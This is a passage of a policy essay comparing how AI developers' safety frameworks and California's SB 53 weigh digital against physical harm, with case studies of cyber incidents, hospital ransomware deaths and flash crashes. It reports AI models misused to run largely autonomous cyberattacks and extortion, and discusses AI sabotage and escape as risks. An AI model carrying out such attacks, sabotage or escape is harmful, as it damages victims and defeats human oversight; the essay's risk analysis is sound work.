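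All three levels refer to additional expected harm "at severe scale". Google doesn't define "severe" by a number of deaths or dollars, so readers can't tell how much financial damage a cyberattack would have to cause, or whether a manipulated election would count without any deaths or financial loss. However, the vague wording could still cover harms that OpenAI's definition excludes.

Google calls the manipulation level exploratory and says it may change substantially. It doesn't recommend tighter protection for the weights of models that reach this level, because it expects the harm to come more slowly and society to be able to defend itself. For cyberattacks, it similarly points to automated defences and people's ability to adapt. For weapons, by contrast, it says that some are hard to defend against, but that the groups a model would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it.

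Slower harm justifies lighter precautions if someone notices it in time. A campaign that shifts opinion over a year gives journalists and rival politicians a chance to respond, which the victims of a nerve agent don't have. But slow harm can be hard to see, especially if a model persuades people one at a time in private conversations. Google does not explain which social defences it has in mind or how well they work.

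These arguments don't affect the security level Google recommends, which is the same for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. That level is meant to stop insiders and well-resourced criminal groups from stealing a model's weights. Google reserves tighter security for models that substantially speed up AI research, and the tightest for models that could fully replace any of its teams working on AI capabilities. Some of its strictest precautions, like some of OpenAI's, are for an ability that involves no physical action.

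Google's framework does treat weapons more strictly in another way. Version 3.1 introduced "tracked capability levels" for risks that are significant but not severe, and among the three kinds of misuse, only weapons have one. A model that reaches such a level needs safeguards and a review of the remaining risk, but not a safety case. Suppose one model could help a small group carry out a chemical attack with a few dozen victims, and another could help a gang shut down a few dozen companies. If Google judged both harms significant but not severe, the framework would require safeguards only for the first model.

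The slower pace of manipulation and the strength of social defences could explain this difference, but Google gives these reasons only for its security recommendations. About the missing levels, it says only that it may add more as its analysis of threats develops. Google may well have simply started with the domain where it had done the most work. Still, this is the clearest case in a major company's framework of a lower bar for a mostly physical harm.

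### Anthropic, Meta, xAI and others

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is narrower. Version 3.4, in effect since July 2026, has four capability thresholds:

- helping people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons;
- replacing the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new ones;
- being able to sabotage high-stakes work, such as the training of later AI models, in a way that makes a global catastrophe much more likely;
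- automating or dramatically speeding up research in fields such as AI, energy and weapons.

None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's framework covers cyberattacks, manipulation, fraud or market disruption. Anthropic defines catastrophic risk as risk of the most severe harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and gives no figures. A collapse of the world's payment systems could fit that description, but Anthropic has no threshold for a model's ability to cause one. Two of the thresholds are about weapons that kill. The other two are about what an AI does inside computer systems and research projects, so the list isn't purely physical.

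Anthropic addresses hacking in other documents. It keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy short on purpose and deals with legal duties elsewhere. It describes its separate compliance framework for SB 53 as covering cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control, with tiers of capability. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* also proposes rules for all large developers that would treat cyberattacks as one of four catastrophic risks. Someone who read only the Responsible Scaling Policy would therefore underestimate how seriously the company takes digital harm. But it is odd for Anthropic to want a law about a risk that has no threshold in its own main policy.

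METR's comparison, last updated in December 2025, covers twelve company frameworks. Ten list cyberattacks, and an eleventh, from Cohere, lists malware. Eleven list biological or chemical weapons. Only two, from Google DeepMind and the chipmaker NVIDIA, list persuasion or manipulation, and none lists disruption of financial markets. Cohere and NVIDIA also include unlawful discrimination, which is non-physical, but METR notes that their frameworks focus on risks in particular uses rather than only on catastrophes.

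METR lists cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks for Meta. For xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, it lists loss of control and malicious use, including cyber weapons and weapons of mass destruction. Neither entry mentions markets. However, the cybersecurity section of Meta's February 2025 framework includes widespread economic damage to people or companies from large-scale scams among its catastrophic outcomes. Scammers can cause this damage without breaking a machine, injuring anyone or even hacking a computer, because they can persuade victims to send money.

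Meta's framework, as quoted by METR, sets thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. Criminals already run large scams with call centres and ordinary software, so the fraud outcome might not cover a model that only made fraud cheaper. OpenAI's "net new" criterion is broader here, because it counts an outcome as new if nobody could previously achieve it at the same cost.

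### How many dollars equal a death

California's severity threshold implies that one death is equivalent to $20 million in damage. OpenAI's threshold uses inexact figures, "thousands" of deaths and "hundreds of billions" of dollars, but reasonable minimum readings of 2,000 deaths and $200 billion give $100 million per death.

An official figure to compare these with is the value of a statistical life, which US agencies base on what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to reduce that risk by 1 in 100,000, they would together pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation set that value for 2024, and it uses such values to decide whether safety measures are worth their cost.

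| Severity threshold | Implied dollars per death | Official value of the deaths | Dollar threshold divided by that value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 deaths or $1 billion | $20 million | $685 million | 1.5 |
| 2,000 deaths or $200 billion | $100 million | $27.4 billion | 7.3 |

By this measure, both thresholds are harder to reach through economic damage than through deaths. The difference is small in California, where a dollar of damage counts for about 70% of what it would at the official value. In OpenAI's framework, it counts for only about 14%. A cyberattack that did $100 billion of damage and hurt nobody would fall below OpenAI's threshold, although that damage is equivalent to about 7,300 deaths at the official value.

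Different readings of OpenAI's words change the size of this gap a lot, but not its direction. The implied rate falls to about $22 million per death with 9,000 deaths and $200 billion, and rises to $450 million with 2,000 deaths and $900 billion. Both are still above $13.7 million. OpenAI probably didn't choose its figures with this calculation in mind, so they are better evidence of what the framework does than of what the company values.

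One reason to set a higher threshold for economic losses is William Bishop's point that some losses are only transfers. This would justify the whole gap for California's threshold if about 30% of the losses were transfers. For OpenAI's threshold, the share would have to be about 86%, which is plausible for a fraud but not for an attack that destroys data or stops factories. Another reason is that a government can compensate people for lost savings but not for their own deaths. An attack that kills 2,000 people would also usually do economic damage, so its full cost would be well above $27.4 billion.

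Other omissions from the calculation shift the comparison in the opposite direction. Both thresholds count a serious injury the same as a death, but the Department of Transportation values an injury it classes as "serious" at about a tenth of a death. Fifty such injuries would be valued at roughly $70 million, so California's dollar threshold is about 14 times as high as its threshold for injuries of that kind. Large economic losses also harm health when people lose their jobs or hospitals run out of money, which a count of direct deaths would miss.

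Neither threshold combines deaths and economic damage. An attack that killed 1,000 people and did $150 billion of damage would miss both parts of OpenAI's definition on the readings above. At the official value per death, its total cost would be about $164 billion, six times the value of the 2,000 deaths that would meet the definition on their own. A simple fix would be to use a combined total, which could still give deaths extra weight.

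The value of a statistical life is a doubtful guide to catastrophes. It comes from choices about small, everyday risks, such as how much extra pay workers want for dangerous jobs. People may reasonably care more about 2,000 deaths in one attack than about 2,000 deaths in separate car accidents. They may also care more about $200 billion lost by people with no savings than about the same sum lost by rich investors, but both losses count equally in a dollar total.

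The frameworks provide no way to compare harms that are neither injuries nor economic losses with those that are. Lowering the dollar threshold from $200 billion to $1 billion would include many more cyberattacks and frauds, but it would do little to include a stolen election or a leak of a whole country's psychiatric records.

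## Harm through software: cyber incidents

Several times in the past decade, software alone has caused losses of more than a billion dollars. Most of the losses came from computers that stopped working and from the factories, hospitals and airlines that could not run without them, and little came from physical damage. Some people have also died, though the evidence comes mainly from hospital statistics rather than accounts of the incidents. The first four incidents described here, three attacks and an accident, had no known connection with AI, but they bear on the second premise of the undercounting argument, that purely digital influence can do harm as severe as physical influence can.

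### NotPetya and WannaCry

NotPetya began in Ukraine on 27 June 2017. Attackers had broken into the company behind M.E.Doc, a widely used accounting program, and sent out their malware as a routine update. Inside a network, the malware collected passwords from each computer's memory and used them, along with a flaw in Windows, to spread to other machines without anyone clicking on anything. It then scrambled the data that a computer needs to start up and find its files. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying was useless because the attackers had no means of restoring the data.

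The malware spread through the internal networks of multinational companies with offices in Ukraine. The shipping company Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in about ten days and put its loss at up to $300 million. Merck's $1.4 billion loss led to its dispute with its insurers. Worldwide damage is usually put at $10 billion, a figure Breached.Company repeats. It comes from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser, confirmed to Wired in 2018. The White House did not publish the calculation, so the figure is best read as an order of magnitude.

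NotPetya had some effects close to physical harm. Staff at Chernobyl had to monitor radiation by hand. According to US prosecutors, a Pennsylvania hospital group could not use its cardiology, radiology and surgery systems for about a week. Nobody seems to have studied whether its patients came to harm.

WannaCry had struck six weeks earlier, on 12 May 2017, through the same flaw in Windows. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries before a security researcher found a way to switch it off that evening. The National Audit Office found that it affected at least 80 of England's 236 hospital trusts, although it wasn't aimed at Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The malware infected 34 of those trusts, and the rest were disrupted in other ways, for example because they shut down systems as a precaution.

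*A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) compared hospital records from the week of the attack with a baseline. Total activity across all trusts did not change significantly, but infected hospitals admitted about 6% fewer patients a day. The researchers valued those hospitals' lost activity at £5.9 million.

The better-known estimate, £92 million, is about 15 times as high. *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion* reports it as revenue lost over four days, along with almost 20,000 cancelled appointments. But the Department of Health, which produced the figure, attributed about £72 million of it to repairing and restoring computers afterwards. The two estimates therefore conflict less than they seem to, because most of the larger one is unrelated to missed care.

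### CrowdStrike and Jaguar Land Rover

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update. CrowdStrike's software runs deep inside Windows, where an error can stop the whole machine. The update made the software try to read a 21st item from a list of 20, which crashed the computer. When the computer restarted, it loaded the same update and crashed again.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers had crashed by then. Because these computers could not start, they could not easily receive a correction, and technicians had to repair many of them one at a time. Nearly all were working again after ten days. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights, and researchers at the University of California San Diego later found disruption at more than 750 American hospitals. Parametrix, a company that models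 such losses for insurers, estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. That estimate does not include losses to smaller firms, foreign firms or stranded passengers.

If an AI agent wrote and released such an update while doing what its user had asked, the loss would fall outside SB 53's definition of a catastrophe, as would a market crash caused by a trading agent following instructions. This gap in AI law comes from a condition about conduct and is unrelated to the distinction between physical and digital harm. OpenAI's definition of severe harm has no such condition.

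The attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) was deliberate and had a single target. JLR shut down its own systems to contain the attack. According to MCAC's *Jaguar Land Rover hack is costliest cyber attack in UK history* (2025), production stopped for five weeks from 1 September 2025, and analysts did not expect a full recovery until January 2026. On 23 September, JLR extended the pause by another week while it planned a phased restart, according to its *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025).

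The Cyber Monitoring Centre (CMC), a British non-profit that classifies cyber incidents, estimated that the attack on Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) cost the UK £1.9 billion. Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors* reports that it harmed more than 5,000 other organisations, many of them in the supply chain. JLR bears over half of the cost, according to The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed*. The centre's estimate ranges from £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, excluding any ransom. ITPro's *Former NCSC head says the Jaguar Land Rover attack was the 'single* adds that the total could rise if the attack had significantly affected operational technology, the systems that control machinery.

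No public account describes damage to JLR's assembly lines, but the company could not use them. The *Tallinn Manual* records disagreement among its experts over whether this kind of loss counts as damage. For the suppliers, the effect was the same as if a fire had closed the factory.

Insured losses are much smaller than total losses. Property Claim Services, which tracks insurance claims, put insurers' losses from NotPetya at about $3 billion, mostly under policies that weren't designed for cyberattacks. Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of the $5.4 billion loss from the CrowdStrike failure. JLR reportedly had no cyber policy in force, and teiss reports that the British government backed a £1.5 billion loan to the company instead. Insured figures are more reliable because insurers check claims before paying them, but a framework that relied on them would probably place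 the CrowdStrike failure below $1 billion.

Intent is an equally poor guide to how much harm an incident causes. CrowdStrike's mistake cost about twice as much as the attack on JLR, and the malware that hit the NHS was not aimed at it.

### Deaths during ransomware attacks on hospitals

Ransomware locks an organisation's computers until someone pays. In a hospital, staff can lose access to patient records, scans and the systems that dispense drugs. It is unclear whether patients die as a result, because hospitals sometimes give people more treatment than they need, and individual deaths are hard to attribute to the attack. For example, if a patient with sepsis dies after their test results arrive late, the death certificate will list sepsis as the cause.

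The best evidence comes from *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026), a study of American hospitals. The team built a database of 374 ransomware attacks on healthcare providers from 2016 to 2021. An earlier version of the study with the same title (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay) reports that 74 of those attacks affected 163 hospitals. The researchers linked the attacks to claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65.

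They looked at patients who were already in hospital when an attack began, since the hospital could not have chosen them in response to it. These patients can't simply be compared with those who had left in the previous five weeks, because people who stay longer tend to be sicker. The study therefore measured the same gap at hospitals that were not under attack, in the same state but a different hospital region, and subtracted it:

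effect of attack = gap in death rates at attacked hospitals − gap in death rates at other hospitals

In their appendix, Neprash and colleagues estimate the effect at 1.27 percentage points, against an average death rate of 3.7%. That is about one extra death for every 80 patients already in hospital. The standard error of 0.44 points implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 2.1 points. When the researchers instead used hospitals attacked later as the comparison, the effect was 1.40 points. These estimates correspond to a relative increase of 34% to 38%, the range given in the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026).

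The result is fairly robust. The main estimate stayed between 1.18 and 1.27 points after adjusting for patients' age, illnesses and treatment. Leaving out the two largest attacks lowered it to 1.15 and made it less certain, with a standard error of 0.60. The earlier version of the study found a smaller effect, 0.77 points, with a 7% probability of a result at least that large if attacks had no effect. That version found larger effects for attacks that led hospitals to divert ambulances or delay care, and among Black patients.

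A more serious doubt is that the earlier version found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital. Some patients may have died only a few weeks sooner, or in hospital rather than at home. The 30-day measure may also be too noisy to show the effect, because it includes many deaths unrelated to the hospital's computers. The study is good evidence that attacks raise deaths in hospital, but weaker evidence of how much life the patients lost.

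Researchers estimate that 74 attacks killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients between 2016 and 2021, an average of less than one per attack (SecureWorld, 2024). Deaths among younger patients would add to that total.

These deaths may well have been the largest part of the harm. McGlave and colleagues estimated that an average hospital lost about $1.5 million in revenue, or roughly $245 million across the 163 hospitals, and nearby hospitals treated most of the patients who went elsewhere. At the US Department of Transportation's value of $13.7 million per death, the 42 to 67 deaths are valued at $575 million to $918 million. This comparison excludes hospitals' repair costs, and it is debatable whether the department's figure suits elderly patients who were already very ill.

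Evidence is mixed on whether a cyberattack on one hospital harms patients at others nearby. Neprash and colleagues found no significant increase in deaths at neighbouring hospitals. But a review, *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, cites a study of people who had a cardiac arrest outside hospital and were taken by ambulance to hospitals near one under attack. The share who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5%. The study included few patients, so the exact size of the fall is unreliable, but a few minutes' delay would matter most in cardiac arrest.

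For WannaCry, Ghafur and colleagues found no increase in deaths, but they counted only deaths in emergency departments, so they would have missed the kind of inpatient deaths found in the American study. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* does link WannaCry to higher hospital mortality in 2017, by about 7.3 points on a standard index. The malware is unlikely to have caused all of this increase. If 100 on the index means the expected number of deaths, a one-week disruption would have had to cause as many extra deaths as hospitals would normally see in nearly four weeks. Hospitals with outdated computers probably had other problems too, which may explain some of the increase.

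Investigators have occasionally linked a single death to a cyberattack. In 2025, a London hospital trust confirmed that a long wait for a blood test, caused by an attack on its laboratory supplier the year before, had contributed to a patient's death. In an earlier German case, prosecutors investigated the death of a woman whose ambulance was diverted to a more distant hospital, but could not show that the delay killed her.

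This is a problem for rules that make reporting depend on injury, as SB 53 does for loss of control. If an escaped model disabled a hospital's computers, the developer would have little chance of learning within the 15-day deadline whether anyone had died as a result. The American study covers attacks up to 2021 but appeared in its final form only in 2026. The injury condition can therefore exclude fatal incidents because nobody can identify the victims.

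### What AI has changed

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The attackers broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and that people stepped in for only four to six important decisions in each campaign. The model also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

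Three months earlier, the company had described a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and to decide how much to demand from each, sometimes more than $500,000. In the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, nobody directed OpenAI's models to attack Hugging Face.

None of these operations caused losses close to NotPetya's, and no published account links them to a death. They do show that attacks now need less skilled labour. Stuxnet's makers had to learn a great deal about one plant, and a gang that wants to extort a company has to spend time inside its network. If AI can do most of that work, the most likely early result is more attacks of moderate size. A thousand extortion cases that cost $2 million each would total $2 billion, but none would individually approach a billion-dollar threshold. The hospital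 attacks already follow this pattern. Together they may have killed more than 50 people, which is California's threshold for a catastrophe, but the law counts each incident separately.

It is also unclear whether the Chinese campaign meets California's condition that a model act without "meaningful human oversight". Someone who makes half a dozen decisions while software does the rest is hardly supervising it in a way that protects anyone, but a lawyer could argue that the campaign had such oversight because people approved the main steps.

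In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They informed the US government first, named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. The weaknesses have not yet hurt anybody, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. The newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers are not affected, and both companies plan to move their own systems to them in the first half of 2027. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is valid and concerns algorithms in current use.

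Cryptography keeps messages secret and lets a computer check that an update comes from the company named on it. The attackers behind NotPetya had to break into a supplier before they could send malware as an update. Someone who could forge the proof of origin might imitate many suppliers without breaking into any of them. An eavesdropper can also record encrypted messages now and read them once someone finds a way to decrypt them, and no later repair would make those messages private again. The companies have not said which algorithms are affected, so it is unclear how far either danger applies.

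If no injury or loss has occurred, an incident trigger that depends on either would not require a report, but a capability threshold such as OpenAI's for cybersecurity could still apply.

### Two severity scales

Governments and insurers were ranking cyber incidents before AI companies wrote their frameworks. The US government published its Cyber Incident Severity Schema in July 2016 with a presidential directive on responding to major incidents. The annexes to the *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* define six levels:

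| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5, Emergency | Imminent threat to wide-scale critical infrastructure services, national government security or lives |
| 4, Severe | Likely significant impact on public health or safety, national security, economic security, foreign relations or civil liberties |
| 3, High | Likely demonstrable impact on any of these or on public confidence |
| 2, Medium | Possible impact on any of these |
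| 1, Low | Impact unlikely |
| 0, Baseline | Unsubstantiated or inconsequential |

Apart from the mention of lives at the top, these definitions give physical harm no special place, listing economic security and civil liberties beside public health. The schema does give physical harm more weight in another part, which ranks what the attacker meant to do. The Christian Science Monitor's *Experts* reports that intentions to "cause a physical consequence" or damage computer hardware rank near the top, far above stealing sensitive information or committing a financial crime.

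Herb Lin, a security researcher at Stanford, called this ranking "clearly nonsense". Lin argued that a theft of $1 billion from the Federal Reserve would probably matter more than cutting power to a town of 20,000 people. Harry and Gallagher (2017), in *Categorizing and Assessing the Severity of Disruptive Cyber Events*, make a similar objection about hardware. Damaged equipment may cause only a brief interruption if the owner has spares, and it matters much less at a youth football league than at an electricity company.

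The schema also relies heavily on the judgement of the person applying it. Harry and Gallagher show that the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures could be rated level 1 if it hurt only the company or level 3 if it was an assault on free speech, and could have been rated level 4 if it had led to military retaliation. They propose scoring disruption by its scope, magnitude and duration, none of which depends on whether anything broke. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has since added a scoring system. Its *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* list factors such as the effect on an organisation's functions, the information lost and how easily the organisation can recover.

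The Cyber Monitoring Centre rates cyber events on a five-category scale. According to CIR Magazine's *CMC launches first ever cyber event severity scale*, the centre considers events that affect several organisations and might cost more than £100 million, then rates them by total cost and the number of organisations that lost at least £1,000. Infosecurity Magazine's *New UK Cyber Monitoring Centre Introduces 'Richter Scale' for Cyber-Attacks* reports that the cost includes lost business, data restoration, extortion payments and knock-on effects. It excludes fines, legal liability and effects on individuals, partly because these figures are not available soon after an event and partly because many such payments only transfer a cost between parties.

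The second reason is William Bishop's argument about transfers, which holds for a fine but not for a missed operation or a leaked medical history. In a trial run, the centre reviewed the 2023 attack on the file-transfer service MOVEit, which exposed the personal data of around 64 million people. Computer Weekly cites it as an example of how the most discussed attacks were not always the most damaging to the economy. This mismatch is almost bound to occur with a leak of personal data when the scale leaves out individuals.

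The centre placed the JLR attack in Category 3, which covers losses of £1 billion to £5 billion, according to NFDA's *Cyber attack on JLR triggers £1.9bn economic impact* (2025). If the same attack had hit an American carmaker, its effects would probably have put it at level 3 on the US schema, because the economic impact was demonstrable. British car production fell by more than a quarter that September, which pulled down national output for the month. Someone could argue for level 4 by calling the impact significant. But the attackers seem to have been criminals who stole data, so a ranking by intention would put the attack well below one meant to break a single generator.

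WannaCry's effect on the NHS produces the opposite result. The NHS lost £92 million, just below the Cyber Monitoring Centre's threshold for considering an event, and the cancelled operations would not add to that figure. On the US schema, the effect on public health would justify level 3 or perhaps level 4. Neither scale is reliable for both cases, because the Centre's scale measures economic loss well but omits harm to patients, and the US schema has no consistent way to measure the size of a loss.

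Some countries assess several kinds of harm side by side. CSIS's *A Cyberattack Severity Classification Framework for the Republic of Korea* describes a Canadian test that rates harm under headings for public health, financial loss, government services, national security and reputation. None of the headings is about whether the damage is physical.

### Which incidents pass the thresholds

The table compares the four incidents with California's $1 billion threshold and with $200 billion, the minimum reading of OpenAI's.

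| Incident | Estimated total loss | Above $1 billion? | Increase needed to reach $200 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya | $10 billion | Yes | 20 times |
| CrowdStrike | $5.4 billion | Yes | 37 times |
| Jaguar Land Rover | $2.5 billion | Yes | 80 times |
| WannaCry, NHS only | $118 million | No | About 1,700 times |

The result for WannaCry depends on which losses count as part of the incident. The risk-modelling company Cyence estimated the worldwide cost at up to $4 billion, which would be well above the lower threshold.

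The three incidents that pass the $1 billion threshold do so when all economic losses are counted. Most of the JLR and CrowdStrike losses came from lost sales, lost production and cancelled flights, so both could fall below $1 billion if California's law excludes lost income. NotPetya is the most likely to still qualify because it destroyed data on a huge scale, but much of its $10 billion in losses was also lost business.

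No incident in this record caused losses near $200 billion. A loss of that size would probably require an attack on something that most of the economy uses at once. In 2023 Lloyd's of London modelled a hypothetical attack on a major payments system and estimated that it would cost the world $3.5 trillion in output over five years. The estimate involves guesswork, but such a loss would exceed OpenAI's threshold many times over without requiring any physical damage.

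## Harm through markets: flash crashes and trading failures

Automated trading can cause large losses without a break-in or a physical act. Even when every program has permission to trade and follows its instructions, the programs' reactions to one another can cause losses. Markets are therefore a useful test of whether purely digital influence can do severe harm. However, it is harder to judge how severe the harm is when the sums are enormous but much of the loss can reverse within minutes.

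### The crash of 6 May 2010

A flash event is a very fast move in market prices, usually driven by automated trading and often largely reversed. The best-documented one occurred in US markets on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. Staff of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint reconstruction of it about five months later.

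Prices were already falling that day because of worries about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m. a fund manager began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures contracts that track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, so shareholders can sell E-Minis to protect against a fall. The fund manager used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume and ignored price and time. It finished in about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of similar size had taken the same firm more than five hours.

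The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms that use computers to trade within fractions of a second and try not to hold much for long. They soon held more contracts than they wanted and began to sell as well. Between 2:41 and 2:44 the price fell by about 3%.

By then the fast traders were mostly trading with each other, which the regulators called a "hot potato" effect. In the roughly 15 seconds after 2:45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts, or 49% of the total volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

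This trading also sped up the fund manager's program. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, a program set to sell 9% of that volume sells 900 in the next. If fast traders double the volume by passing contracts back and forth, it sells 1,800, even though there are no new buyers. Meanwhile, FOW reports that orders to buy E-Minis, which had stood at about $6 billion at the start of the day, shrank to $58 million. In those same 15 seconds the price dropped another 1.7%.

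At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system automatically stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers returned and the price began to rise, even though the fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51.

A second crisis hit individual shares. Many trading firms had set their systems to stop trading if prices passed certain limits, and the fall in the E-Mini pushed prices past them. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that firms which normally fill small investors' orders themselves sent most of them to the exchanges instead. Almost the only offers left in some shares were "stub quotes", placeholder prices that dealers post because they must always quote a price, and that they never expect anyone to accept. Some shares therefore sold for less than a penny and others for $100,000.

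Any one firm was prudent to stop trading when prices looked wrong. But a crisis can develop if many firms withdraw at once, according to the regulators' findings in *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010). Most prices had recovered by 3 p.m., and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their earlier level. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points before closing 348 down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

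### The dispute over the cause

CME Group, which owns the exchange, rejected the regulators' account. In its reply, reprinted in *CME Questions SEC-CFTC Flash Crash Conclusions* (2010), it called the 75,000 contracts ordinary hedging and said they made up only 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume, and less than 9% while the program was running. The seller, which press reports named as the fund manager Waddell & Reed, had denied in May that its trades disrupted the market, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*.

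Both companies had an interest in saying so, but one detail in the regulators' own report supports them. The program sold about 35,000 contracts while prices fell and the other 40,000 while they recovered. If the size of the sale alone explained the crash, prices should have kept falling. The regulators' argument depends on how fast the program sold when few people wanted to buy.

Academics have offered other explanations. *The Flash Crash*, a study by Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues, sorted the accounts that traded E-Minis by behavior and classified only 16 of more than 15,000 as high-frequency traders. It concluded that these traders did not start the crash but made it worse. David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara argued in 2011 that orders had been growing more one-sided for hours, until dealers expected to lose money and left the market. Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko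 replied that the warning measure behind this argument peaked after the crash, not before it.

In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, which made it look as if more people wanted to sell. Sarao pleaded guilty the next year, but it remains unclear how much his orders contributed to the crash.

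Several of these accounts could be true at once. The regulators' account doesn't require any program to have been faulty. A developer who tested the selling program, a fast trader's program and a dealer's safety limit separately could have approved all three. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* states more generally that firms' collective behaviour can threaten the financial system even when each firm manages its own risks well.

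### Knight Capital and the false tweet

Knight Capital's failure on 1 August 2012 was simpler, because one firm's software caused it. Knight, a large American broker, had installed new code on only seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to exchanges. On the eighth, incoming orders switched on a function that Knight no longer used. That function was supposed to stop once it had bought or sold enough shares, but Knight had moved the code that kept count in 2005, so the function kept sending orders.

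The SEC found that Knight, while trying to fill 212 customer orders, made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in 45 minutes. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it didn't own. Knight lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

Knight had a chance to prevent this. The SEC reported that an internal system sent staff 97 emails identifying an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Once trading began, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made all eight behave like the faulty one.

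Knight did not benefit from a rebound as most shareholders had in 2010, and the exchanges cancelled trades in only a handful of stocks. The loss nearly bankrupted the firm, and the SEC later fined it $12 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). A group of investors saved the company, which then merged with a rival, Getco, as Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches 12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown* reports.

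On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press news agency and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. By a widely quoted estimate, the tweet cut the value of the companies in the S&P 500 by about $136 billion within minutes. The selling could have come from trading programs that scan headlines for alarming words, programs that react to falling prices, or people who believed the tweet, but nobody has established how much came from each. The agency and the White House quickly denied the story, and prices recovered almost at once.

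The hackers broke into a news agency's account, but not into any exchange or trading system. A false report from their own account could have had the same effect if enough traders had trusted it. The message led to the loss through people's beliefs, computer systems and a market, and it would be hard to single out one of these as the real cause.

### Paper losses, transfers and real losses

The $136 billion fall in market value in 2013 and Knight's $460 million loss measure different things. A fall in paper value lowers the price at which owners could sell. A transfer moves money from one trader to another. A real loss leaves the economy with fewer goods, services or working businesses than it would otherwise have had.

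Suppose investors own 100 billion shares at $100 each, worth $10 trillion in all. The price drops to $90 and returns to $100 within the hour. While the price is at $90, news outlets can truthfully report a loss of $1 trillion.

Most owners didn't trade during that hour and lost nothing. Suppose 1 billion shares changed hands at an average price of $94. The sellers gave up $6 a share, or $6 billion, and the buyers gained the same amount. Suppose the crash also does lasting damage. A broker fails, and winding it up uses $300 million of work that could have gone elsewhere. A company cancels a share sale that would have paid for a factory worth $200 million more than it cost to build.

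| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Fall in paper value | $1 trillion |
| Transfer from sellers to buyers | $6 billion |
| Real loss | $500 million |

The real loss is one two-thousandth of the headline figure, but the transfer still matters to the people who lost money. Someone with a standing order to sell if the price fell below $95 might have lost part of a pension to a faster trader, and may reasonably consider that harm. Most of Knight's loss was also a transfer, since the firms on the other side of its bad trades kept the gains.

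A crash costs much more when it forces people to sell. Suppose a fund buys $100 million of shares with $10 million of its own money and $90 million of borrowed money. A 10% fall wipes out the fund's $10 million. If the lender sells the shares then, the fund gets nothing back when the price recovers an hour later. If many lenders sell at once, the price falls further, the lenders start to lose money, and they may cut lending to businesses that owned no shares.

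Something similar happened in the British government bond market in September 2022. As prices fell, lenders demanded more collateral from funds that managed pension money. The funds sold bonds to raise it, which pushed prices down further. The Bank of England bought about £19 billion of bonds to stop the spiral.

If the $1 trillion fall in the example lasted for months, and the cut in lending shrank a $30 trillion economy by 1%, the real loss would be $300 billion, 600 times the loss in the first version, even though the fall was the same size. In October 1987, the Dow fell by more than 22% in one day, but the American economy kept growing, partly because the Federal Reserve made sure that banks could go on lending. The crisis of 2008 had no single day as bad, but it brought down large banks and caused a deep recession.

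Flash crashes have so far been at the less costly end of this range. They are weak evidence that automated trading causes catastrophic harm, though they better illustrate how it could start a crisis if prices did not recover.

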